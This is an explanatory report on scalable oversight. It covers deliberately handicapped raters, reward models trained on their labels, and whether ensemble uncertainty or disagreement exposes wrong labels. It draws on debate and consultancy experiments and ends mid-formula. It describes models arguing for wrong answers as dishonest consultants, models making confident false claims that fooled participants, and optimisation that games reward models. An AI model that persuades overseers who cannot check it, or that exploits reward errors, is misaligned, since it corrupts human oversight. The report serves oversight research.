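# Deliberately handicapped raters and whether reward-model uncertainty catches their errors

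## What a handicapped rater is and what the design measures

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings, in which people or other AI models compare two answers and mark the better one. Raters sometimes choose wrongly, and the risk grows when they know less than the system that wrote the answers. A handicapped rater is a person or model that labels data under an experimenter's limit on information, time or ability. Researchers impose these limits so that they can withhold the true answer from the rater and count the mistakes.

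*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports an experiment of this kind. A judge chooses between two answers to a hard reading-comprehension question about a story the judge has not read. Two debaters who have read the story each argue for a different answer and show the judge short quotes from it. The experimenters have the answer key, so they know which verdicts are wrong.

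Suppose a handicapped rater gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. The label gap, which is the share of cases in which the rater's label differs from the ground truth, is then 20%. The ground truth is the answer from the better source, which the rater never sees and which is used only to score the results. If a model is trained on the rater's 100 labels without the ground truth, the experimenter can check whether anything in the trained model distinguishes the 20 wrong labels, but an ordinary developer can't because they have no ground truth to compare against.

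### From ratings to a reward model

A reward model learns from ratings to score answers. It is usually a language model with its final layer changed, so that it puts out a single number instead of text. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt, answer A, answer B, and a mark on the one that the rater picked. Raters supply no scores, so the scores have to come out of the comparisons. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

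P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as the model can make them. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the rater's choice. In the example, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest at a score difference of 0.85, where the formula gives A a probability of 0.70. Training uses only the raters' choices, not the correct answer, so the fitted difference is still 0.85 if A is wrong and the 70 raters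 were fooled.

Developers then train a second model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Label errors therefore matter beyond the cases where they occur, because this training also pushes the second model toward mistakes that the reward model scores highly.

### How experimenters make a rater worse

The story experiments withhold information from the judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses QuALITY, a set of questions on long texts, and keeps the text from the judges. It adds a naive judge and an expert judge as the worst and best cases for comparing accuracy. It also caps each transcript at 900 words and runs each judgement twice with the debaters' order swapped, because model judges tend to favour long arguments and certain positions. Without such controls, some of the measured gap would come from those biases but be attributed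 to the missing text.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) formalizes the same set-up. Every question has a true answer of 0 or 1, both debaters read the source, and the judge sees only the transcript. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true answer, and the label gap is one minus that accuracy.

Other experimenters limit people's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes for questions on a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

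The remaining handicap is low ability. The rater is usually a smaller or less capable model, called a weak labeler, though experimenters also recruit people with no training in the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses both kinds of rater. Its debaters are copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and its judges range from non-expert people to open models with a few billion parameters. The paper argues that a general difference in ability covers more than a difference in access to one text, including skill at persuasion. It acknowledges as a limitation that the size of the difference varies between judges and is smallest for the commercial models.

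Ability and information are poor substitutes for each other. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared model judges with and without the source document needed to check a text. A frontier judge without the source scored 0.119 lower than a mid-tier judge with it (interval 0.092 to 0.153). On one set of news summaries, the judge without the source still found 93% of the errors, but it also flagged correct sentences. So two handicaps that produce equal label gaps may produce quite different wrong labels, and a method that flags one kind may miss the other.

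The truth can also come from several sources, including readers with no time limit, experts in the field, and, for computer code, unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its output. Experiments with weak labelers may have to use a stronger model's answer as the truth. None of these sources is perfect. Unit tests check only the behaviour that their author thought of, and a stronger model makes errors of its own. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* cites earlier work in which readers who had the text reached 89% accuracy on the harder QuALITY questions. Such readers get about one answer in nine wrong without any handicap, so a label gap is more informative when compared with the unhandicapped rater's gap.

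### The four steps

To test whether uncertainty finds wrong labels, an experimenter has to do the following.

1. Collect labels from handicapped raters, and keep the ground truth apart.
2. Train a reward model on the handicapped labels alone.
3. Read off the reward model's uncertainty for each labelled case.
4. Bring in the ground truth and check whether uncertainty is higher where the labels are wrong.

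The ground truth must not leak into the earlier steps. An experimenter who tries ten measures of uncertainty and keeps the one that best matches the ground truth has used it to build the method, which a developer without ground truth could not do. In step 3, a large reward model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and its uncertainty on them will then be low. It is safer to measure the uncertainty for each case with a reward model trained without that case.

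Debate experiments mostly measure only how often the judge is wrong. This shows the size of the label gap but not how a reward model would respond to it.

Anyone who does go further has to keep apart three quantities that sound alike. Rater error is a mismatch between the handicapped label and the truth. Reward-model error is a mismatch between the reward model's higher-scored answer and the truth. Disagreement between reward model and rater is a mismatch between those two, whatever the truth may be. An invented set of 100 two-answer questions shows how they come apart:

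| | Reward model agrees with the rater | Reward model disagrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right (70 cases) | 62 cases, reward model right | 8 cases, reward model wrong |
| Rater wrong (30 cases) | 18 cases, reward model wrong | 12 cases, reward model right |

Rater error is 30%, reward-model error is 26% and disagreement is 20%. The reward model makes slightly fewer errors than the raters who trained it, which can happen when it learns what many labels have in common and ignores one-off mistakes. A developer without the answer key sees only the 20 disagreements. Treating each of them as a wrong label would find 12 of the 30 real errors and wrongly flag 8 correct labels. The 18 cases in the lower left are worrying because the rater and the reward model are both wrong, so disagreement doesn't reveal them.

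Published accuracy figures for reward models often measure agreement with held-out labels from the same kind of rater. In the invented set, that figure would be 80%, while accuracy against the truth is 74%.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Reward-model uncertainty is any number meant to express how unsure the reward model is. The measure that takes the least computation is the preference probability from the Bradley-Terry formula, where a value near 50% indicates uncertainty. Another measure uses an ensemble of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starts. The experimenter treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty.

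The two numbers measure different things. Suppose five ensemble members give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 in one comparison, and all give it 0.5 in another. The average is 0.5 both times. The members probably disagree in the first comparison because the training set held few like it, so each member's prediction depended largely on its random initialization. More labels of the same sort would bring the predictions closer together. The members probably all predict 0.5 in the second comparison because the training labels for similar comparisons are noisy, with raters evenly divided. More labels from the same raters would leave the prediction at 0.5. Statisticians call uncertainty from scarce data epistemic and uncertainty from noisy labels aleatoric.

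Entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty, quantifies the difference. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit in both comparisons. The members' own predictions have an average entropy of 0.74 bits in the split case and 1 bit in the unanimous one. Subtracting this average from the 1 bit gives the part that comes from disagreement within the ensemble, which is 0.26 bits in the split case and zero in the unanimous one.

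The part of a reward model's uncertainty that should flag a wrong label depends on the kind of error. Random errors, which no feature of the case predicts, tend to divide raters and pull predictions toward 50%. Systematic errors follow from a feature of the case, so a model can learn to repeat them, and if most raters make the same mistake, the whole ensemble may learn to make it confidently.

In ordinary use, a prediction near 50% can also mean that the two answers are equally good. Questions with a single right answer rule this out, which is one reason so much of this work uses multiple-choice tests, even though developers mostly want reward models for open-ended answers.

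### Scoring the flags with AUROC

Flagging a label means marking it as probably wrong without looking at the ground truth. Step 4 measures how well the flags work, usually with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a flagging score ranks a random wrong label above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If two wrong labels have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right labels have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right label. The wrong label has the higher uncertainty in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the reward model tends to assign lower uncertainty to wrong labels than to right ones, and a developer who used its uncertainty to choose which labels to check would do worse than by choosing at random.

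AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off for "uncertain", but it ignores how common errors are. For example, a cut-off might catch 80% of wrong labels and also flag 20% of right ones. With a label gap of 30%, 63% of the flagged labels would be wrong. With a label gap of 2%, the AUROC could be the same, but only about 8% of the flagged labels would be wrong, so a team rechecking them would spend nearly all its time on correct ones.

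### Where the design comes from

The idea of measuring weak supervision against a better source that takes no part in the supervision goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. She noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, contained a great deal of medical knowledge but did not reliably give good health advice, because it had been trained to imitate internet text. She wanted practice at drawing out such knowledge on tasks where no simple rule scores the answer. This excluded the game of Go, where winning and losing already provide the signal.

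Her recipe is called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, people who are fluent in only one of two languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could. She listed ways to separate the human workers' good judgments from "noise / mistakes" among the things likely to help. Flagging wrong labels by reward-model uncertainty is an attempt to do this.

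The closest existing work Cotra could point to was a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human feedback to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries beat human-written ones but did not go much beyond what the raters could evaluate. Optimising too hard against the reward model also produced repetitive and offensive summaries.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol. The non-experts may take no help from the experts, not even from written material, because the exercise is practice for a situation in which there will be no experts. The experts judge the result only at the end. The same paper allows an existing answer key to replace the experts, but the experiment then can't show how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

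Researchers handicap raters deliberately because no one can check the labels when a system outperforms every available rater. The developer of such a system has the labels, the reward model's scores and its uncertainty, but can't count the wrong labels and so can't learn whether the uncertainty tracks them. An experimenter with a handicapped rater has the same data plus the correct answers. For systems better than every expert, Cotra suggested hindsight as a partial substitute. In her example, one stock-price model is trained on analysts' feedback and another on actual prices over a year, and the two are then compared. She thought it reasonable to check a method this way during research, but called it "scary" to depend entirely on such delayed outcomes for training.

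## Which label errors uncertainty can reveal

A reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices, so its uncertainty depends on how predictable those choices are. Whether it is also more uncertain where the labels are wrong depends on how the errors are distributed across comparisons, as a worked example of 1,000 comparisons shows. In each comparison one answer is truly better, and the experimenter knows which. The reward model was trained on a much larger set of labels from the same raters, which includes none of the 1,000. It can distinguish kinds of comparison, and for each kind it predicts the share of raters who would pick each answer, which is the best that training on their labels can achieve.

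A reward model's uncertainty, taken here from its preference probability, doesn't depend on which answer the rater chose. Its disagreement with the label is one minus the probability it gives to the recorded choice. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred, its disagreement is 0.2 when the rater picked A and 0.8 when the rater picked B, while its uncertainty is the same in both cases.

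### Random flips

Suppose the raters always recognise the better answer but accidentally choose the wrong one in 200 of the 1,000 labels, and no feature of the comparison predicts these slips. In every kind of comparison, 80% of the labels then favour the better answer, so the reward model gives that answer an 80% chance of being preferred.

The prediction and its uncertainty, 0.72 bits, are the same in all 1,000 comparisons. Every pair of a wrong and a right label is therefore tied on uncertainty. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC of uncertainty is 0.5. Disagreement with the label is 0.8 for all 200 wrong labels and 0.2 for all 800 right ones, so its AUROC is 1. A developer who rechecks every label that contradicts the model's prediction finds all 200 errors without rechecking any correct labels.

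Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, ran 18 error-finding methods on nine English datasets, some of which they had corrupted by changing 5% of the labels at random. They scored rankings by average precision, which is close to 1 if the wrong labels come first and close to the share of wrong labels if the ranking is random. On GUM, a set of words tagged by part of speech, a score that used the probability of the recorded label reached 0.98. A score that ignored the label and used only the gap between the two most probable tags reached 0.05, the level expected by chance. A model's disagreement with the labels reveals random flips only to the extent that the model can predict the correct label. The label-based score fell to 0.27 on film-review sentences with randomly flipped labels, probably because the model was worse at judging them.

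Overall uncertainty rises when labels are noisy. In *Perceptual quality-based model training under annotator label uncertainty*, Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) trained image classifiers on clean labels and on noisy human ones. On rotated test images, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.675 for classifiers trained on clean labels and 2.398 for those trained on noisy ones. A developer could infer from such a rise that the labels are poor, but finding the poor ones requires knowing how uncertainty differs between cases, which an average doesn't show.

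According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), methods for handling label noise often assume that labels flip at random because researchers don't understand well how real annotation errors arise. The paper describes those errors as structured and predictable.

### A mistake that every rater makes

Suppose the raters are right on 800 comparisons and wrong on all 200 comparisons of one recognizable type, such as answers with a citation that looks relevant but doesn't support the claim. The labels for this type are consistent, so the model learns to give the worse answer a probability near 100%. Every prediction is near certain and matches its label. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5, and there are no doubtful cases to recheck.

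Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) warn in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* that if the model and the annotators consistently misread certain cases in the same way, they agree and the errors go undetected. They argue this without measuring it. A second rater would not help in such cases, since all raters would give the same wrong label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also cautions that annotation errors can bias later analyses even when raters agree closely.

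Klie and colleagues sorted the label errors in CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts with marked names, into 50 that at least half the detection methods caught, 78 of medium difficulty and 165 hard ones. About three quarters of the hard ones were inconsistencies, mostly sports teams that annotators had marked sometimes as places and sometimes as organisations. Klie and colleagues' explanation is that these errors were so common that a model trained on the noisy labels could not learn that they were errors. The difficulty levels are partly circular, since a hard error is by definition one that most methods missed, but the definition doesn't explain why so many of the hard errors were inconsistencies.

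Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted errors in reward-model training data directly. From 15,000 human comparisons they took a fifth and changed the label wherever the rater had preferred the shorter answer, which altered 6.56% of all labels. In a parallel set they altered 4.17% of the labels to favour flattering answers. They then trained reward models on the results:

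| Score used to find the altered labels | AUROC, longer answers | AUROC, flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction (uncertainty) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Low probability for the recorded label (disagreement) | 0.616 | 0.585 |

Both scores are only slightly better than guessing, although the planted errors were much milder than a mistake every rater makes. The rule touched only a fifth of the data, so about four in five of the comparisons the shorter answer had won kept their original label. An ideal reward model would still have favoured the shorter answer in these comparisons, and its disagreement with the altered labels would have exposed them. Two things probably prevented this. The original labels were already noisy, and people who rechecked 100 random ones called 13 wrong and 18 ties. The reward model had also trained on the labels it was scoring, so it had partly fitted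 the altered ones.

Ten-fold cross-validation trains a model on nine tenths of the data and scores the remaining tenth, in rotation, so no model scores examples it was trained on. The methods that Klie and colleagues ran found substantially fewer errors without it.

### Guessing on hard pairs

Uncertainty is most useful when raters know the answer to most comparisons and guess on the rest. Suppose they label 700 comparisons correctly and guess at random on 300 hard ones, getting 150 wrong. The reward model predicts 50% on the hard comparisons and gives near certainty on the rest. Marking every label with a prediction near 50% catches all 150 errors, along with 150 labels that are right by luck.

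Each of the 150 wrong labels has higher uncertainty than the 700 easy labels and the same uncertainty as the 150 lucky ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (700 + 75) / 850, or 0.91. An expert who rechecks the 300 marked labels corrects 150 errors, whereas 300 labels drawn at random would contain about 45. The expert also rechecks 150 correct labels, which the model cannot distinguish from the errors because its disagreement with the label is 0.5 on every hard pair.

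In most of the datasets with human errors that Klie and colleagues studied, annotators erred more often where the model was unsure. On five of the six, the average precision of the score that ignored the label was about two to three times the share of wrong labels. On the sixth, CoNLL-2003, where the confusions were consistent, the score barely beat chance. It was at chance on the three randomly corrupted datasets.

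The accuracy of the three reward models completes the comparison. A developer without ground truth sees only the last column.

| Error pattern | Wrong labels | AUROC of uncertainty | AUROC of disagreement with the label | Reward model agrees with the truth | Reward model agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| Shared mistake | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
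| Guessing on hard pairs | 150 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 85% | 85% |

The better a reward model agrees with its raters' labels here, the less it agrees with the truth. A developer who chose the set of raters whose labels a reward model predicts best would pick the raters with the shared mistake.

### Mixtures

Real raters will mix these patterns, and the mixtures show how weakly uncertainty is tied to which answer is better. Suppose the misleading type covers 250 comparisons and raters fall for it 80% of the time, making 200 errors. They label the other 750 correctly. The reward model then gives the worse answer an 80% chance of being preferred on the misleading type and is certain elsewhere, so its uncertainty detects errors with an AUROC of 0.97. Checking only the labels that contradict the model's prediction would find no errors, because those are the 50 correct labels on the misleading type.

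If the same raters also make random errors on 20% of the other 750 comparisons, every prediction assigns 80% probability to one answer. Every comparison then has the same entropy, and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

If the raters instead mislabel all 200 comparisons of the misleading type and 20% of the other 800, the AUROC is 0.22. The model is certain about the 200 wrong labels and unsure about the other 800, four in five of which are right. A team with a limited budget for rechecking that started with the most uncertain labels would therefore recheck mostly correct labels and could miss the 200 wrong ones.

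Majority voting makes this worse. If three independent raters each err 20% of the time, the majority errs 10.4% of the time, but on a type where each rater errs 80% of the time, the majority errs 89.6% of the time. Voting reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent, which removes the uncertainty that might have exposed them.

### Why an ensemble agrees on a shared error

Ensemble members differ in their random starts but minimise the same penalty. With ample data, that penalty has one minimum for each kind of comparison, at the frequency with which raters choose each answer. All members therefore reach 80% when labels are flipped at random, near certainty in the worse answer when raters share a mistake, and 50% on the hard pairs where raters guess. Their spread shrinks to zero in all three cases, even on the hard pairs, where uncertainty is high and half the marked labels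 are wrong. Any remaining spread comes from sparse data, so it helps to find rater errors only if raters also err more on unusual comparisons.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general form of the point. They write each member's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Say there are J members whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. Leaving aside constant offsets between members, the two quantities of interest are:

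Variance of the average score's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Expected disagreement among members = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

When ensemble members share more of their errors, they disagree less and their average score is less accurate. For example, if five members have uncorrelated errors, each with variance 1, the error of their average score has variance 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average's error rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08.

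No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that every ensemble member shares. If every member overrates an answer by one point, its scores can be identical to those of an answer that is truly one point better and scored correctly. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside information or extra assumptions.

The planted-error experiment supports the same conclusion. Min and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training comparison raised the model's errors on a small trusted set. The method detected the altered labels with an AUROC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but using a trusted set from a different dataset lowered the AUROC for length to 0.620. The experimenters knew which bias they had planted and chose trusted comparisons to suit it, so a developer who didn't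 suspect a preference for long answers would do worse. On the unaltered data, people who rechecked the 100 labels with the worst influence scores found 47 wrong, compared with 13 in the random sample.

Outside information also contains errors. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the ground truth looks exactly like an error shared by all ensemble members and leaves their disagreement unchanged. An experimenter with imperfect ground truth will therefore overstate the members' shared error.

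Disagreement is more informative between models that did not learn from the same labels. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to stand in for human users. Disagreement between the models predicted which of the resulting estimates were wrong with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.65 for the entropy of their pooled answers. Such models can err in different directions, but models trained on the same labels from different random starts can't do so when all the labels contain the same error.

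### Little data and pretrained models

The example assumed ample data, and some of its conclusions change when data is scarce. If the misleading type makes up 5 comparisons in 1,000 instead of 200, a reward model may never learn that raters judge it differently. In that case, it will generalize from the other 995 and prefer the better answer, so its disagreement with the label reveals the errors, as it does with random flips. Some ensemble members may also learn the exception while others don't, and then the spread in their predictions helps reveal the errors too.

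Scarce data can also produce errors that the whole ensemble shares. Suppose a kind of comparison has only 25 labels, and 8 of them are wrong by chance where 5 would be expected. All the members train on the same 25 labels, so all are pulled toward predicting that raters choose the better answer 68% of the time, when the true rate is 80%.

The pretrained language model inside a reward model has also already learned a lot about which answers are good, and training on labels may not override all of it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons in different orders. On about 25% of those comparisons, the ten models on average still scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one.

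To check whether those labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, then sorted it by the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged across the reward models. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels with the largest positive differences and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative. Near a difference of zero, it agreed with 54.4%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4 is not ground truth and may share preferences with other pretrained language models, so these figures probably overstate how well the method finds errors. The results still show that a reward model's disagreement with a label can be a strong sign of error when the model has learned something the raters missed.

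The spread among the ten models was less useful. It was lowest when the score difference was moderate and rose when the difference was small or large. In one example, where the two answers were about equally good, the average difference was 0.0027 with a standard deviation of 0.22. In another, where the models strongly preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address, the average was 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. A developer who treated score spread as uncertainty would recheck the clear case first. Converting the scores to probabilities reverses the order, with a spread of about 0.055 for the even pair and 0.0001 for the clear one. Ensemble results therefore depend on whether an experimenter measures spread in scores or in probabilities.

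### What each handicap should produce

These patterns give predictions for the experiments with handicapped raters.

Raters who lack information should produce a mixture of guesses and shared mistakes. A judge who hasn't read the story has to guess when the debaters' quotes leave the question open. Most judges will make the same mistake when the wrong answer seems more plausible without the story, or when the debater defending it is more persuasive. Suppose that, in 1,000 comparisons, judges guess on 200 and get 100 of those wrong, and every judge makes the same error on another 100. If uncertainty is high on the guesses and low elsewhere, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.69. The AUROC should be higher when the answers seem equally plausible without the story, and lower when the wrong answers are written to seem right.

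Time limits should produce guesses too. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, five minutes is a sixth to a third of the time it normally takes to read the story, so a rater who reads straight through will guess on many of the questions about the rest. Uncertainty can reveal these guesses only if the reward model can recognise which questions concern the unread part. Otherwise the guesses look like random flips, and disagreement with the label works better than uncertainty. Hurried raters may also fall back on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue, without data, that errors caused by working conditions average out only if they are independent and centred on the right judgment. If a condition persistently pushes judgments one way, as a time limit does, the errors remain however many labels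 are collected, even if the raters never influence each other.

Weak labelers' errors should be the closest to shared mistakes. A small model run without random sampling always gives the same label to the same comparison, so its errors depend only on the text and a large enough reward model can learn them. With ample data, uncertainty should then detect these errors with an AUROC near 0.5, or lower if the weak labeler is erratic on comparisons it mostly gets right. The reward model's disagreement with the label should help only if pretraining keeps the reward model from copying the mistakes. People without training in a subject should fall in between, guessing on unfamiliar questions and sharing popular misconceptions on those that seem familiar.

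## Judges who lack the expertise or the text

Bowman and colleagues tested two handicaps. One group of participants answered questions from MMLU, which contains practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many of these questions need specialist knowledge that most people lack. Another group answered QuALITY questions under the five-minute limit, so they had the story but not enough time to read all of it. Both tasks offered four options per question.

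Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model, and then another 100 alone. They could question the assistant however they liked. With each answer they chose one of five confidence levels, from 25%, a pure guess among four options, to 100%. They then saw the correct answer, which departs from the sandwiching rule that non-experts get nothing from the better source. Bowman and colleagues accepted this so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

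One person in each group turned out not to be handicapped. Without help they scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, better than the model's best result, and Bowman and colleagues left them out. The design requires this, but it also makes it harder to notice cases in which the assistant doesn't help. The remaining four people per task produced these results:

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
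|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | | 93.5% | |

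Calibration error is the average distance, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to the confident ones.

The assistant cut the average participant's label gap from 43% to 25% on MMLU and from 51% to 23% on QuALITY. Average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. But most of the remaining errors were in high-confidence answers. In the assisted MMLU vote, 84 answers reached the maximum confidence and 81% of them were right, so they accounted for about 16 of the vote's 22 errors. On QuALITY, 89 answers reached the maximum, and they accounted for about 11 of the 14 errors.

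A developer who rechecked every MMLU answer below maximum confidence would find 6 errors among 16 answers, compared with three or four among 16 random answers. As an error flag with a single cut-off, confidence has an AUROC of about 0.57 on MMLU and 0.56 on QuALITY. The counts are small, and a finer confidence scale might detect errors somewhat better.

The votes suggest that this is because participants tended to make the same mistakes. If four people were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, but the assisted MMLU participants reached only 78%. This is partly because some questions are hard for everyone. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept the model's confident false claims because they knew too little to check them. All four were questioning the same model, so it may have led several of them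 to the same wrong answer.

Bowman and colleagues didn't train a reward model on these answers. They used an existing preference model, trained on earlier ratings, to choose the best of the assistant's 20 reasoning attempts, but they didn't compare its scores with the participants' errors.

### Hiding the story

A reader with five minutes may still find the right paragraph by searching for a keyword. Michael and colleagues prevented this by never showing the judge the story.

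1. The researchers pick a QuALITY question that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds of access to the story and that every reader without a time limit got right. They keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.
2. The two debaters read the story and take one answer each, and the judge writes down a starting probability for each answer.
3. The debaters write opening statements of up to 750 characters without seeing each other's. Up to 250 of these characters can be word-for-word quotes, which the software checks and highlights.
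4. The judge reads both statements, can ask questions or comment, and updates the probabilities.
5. The judge then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
6. After the debate everyone sees the correct answer.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops after two extra rounds scores −0.25 with 90% on the correct answer and −3.42 with 90% on the wrong one. Stating 50% at the outset scores −1. Judges do best on average by stating their true confidence, so each verdict comes with a usable measure of the judge's uncertainty.

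In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert, who is assigned to argue for the correct or the wrong answer with equal probability. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one knowledgeable system tries to win the approval of a person who can't check it. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions.

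In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, language models wrote all the arguments over three rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each one. The judges were either 21 people or language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a model judge, tested on 433 questions. It also added two stronger forms of consultancy, in which the judge considers a separate case for each answer but neither expert sees the other's speeches.

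| What the judge had | Michael and colleagues, human judges | *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges | Same paper, model judges | Arnesen and colleagues, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | | 60% | 48% | |
| One consultant | 74% (GPT-4 consultant: 80%) | 78% | 54% | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | | | | 72% |
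| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | | | | 75% |
| Debate | 84% (GPT-4 debaters: 78%) | 88% | 76% | 77% |
| The whole story | 92.5% (estimated ceiling) | about 89% (readers in an earlier study) | 92.5% | |

Withholding the story handicaps judges by a known amount and for a known reason. Model judges scored 48% without the story, about chance, and 92.5% with it, so nearly all their errors came from the missing text. In the human debates, judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, which shows that people who haven't read the story can infer little about the answer from the question. The experimenter can also adjust the handicap by changing the quote limit. At 250 characters per debater per turn, the judge can see up to 1.8% of an average story in each round.

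Accuracy is harder to adjust by changing the time limit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and found almost no difference in accuracy.

The ground truth has errors too. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 13% of them, the question rested on a false premise or the answer key was plainly wrong. Flawed questions and keys, rather than the judge, therefore account for about two percentage points of the 16% of debate verdicts that disagreed with the key.

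### What the judges' confidence revealed

In the human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Judges were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale in every condition. When a dishonest human consultant argued for the wrong answer, 40% of judges accepted it. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. Such a judge may have no sign that anything is missing.

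Confidence was more useful in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Rejecting debate verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%, so about two-thirds of the errors were in the rejected 35%. The AUROC of that single cut-off is about 0.68. Yet only about 23% of the rejected verdicts were wrong, roughly twice the average rate. The less confident answers in Bowman and colleagues' assisted votes had a similar relative error rate, at 1.7 to 1.9 times the average. The debate cut-off caught more errors largely because it rejected far more verdicts.

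These figures describe the rater's own confidence, which a reward model doesn't receive unless the developer records it with the label. Neither paper trained a reward model on the verdicts to check whether it could learn where the raters were unsure.

### A reward model trained on these judgments

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this report's question. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts from the two earlier experiments, in which the human judges had not read the stories. They then used its confidence as the reward for training a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates. The fine-tuned judge was therefore a reward model trained on handicapped labels.

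Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo for two reasons. Its probabilities clustered at the extremes, and it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, so at least 22% of those verdicts were wrong. They took the new judge's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name, which matched its accuracy better than the numbers it wrote out.

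The training step turned that confidence into a preference between two speeches defending the same answer, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(speech 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

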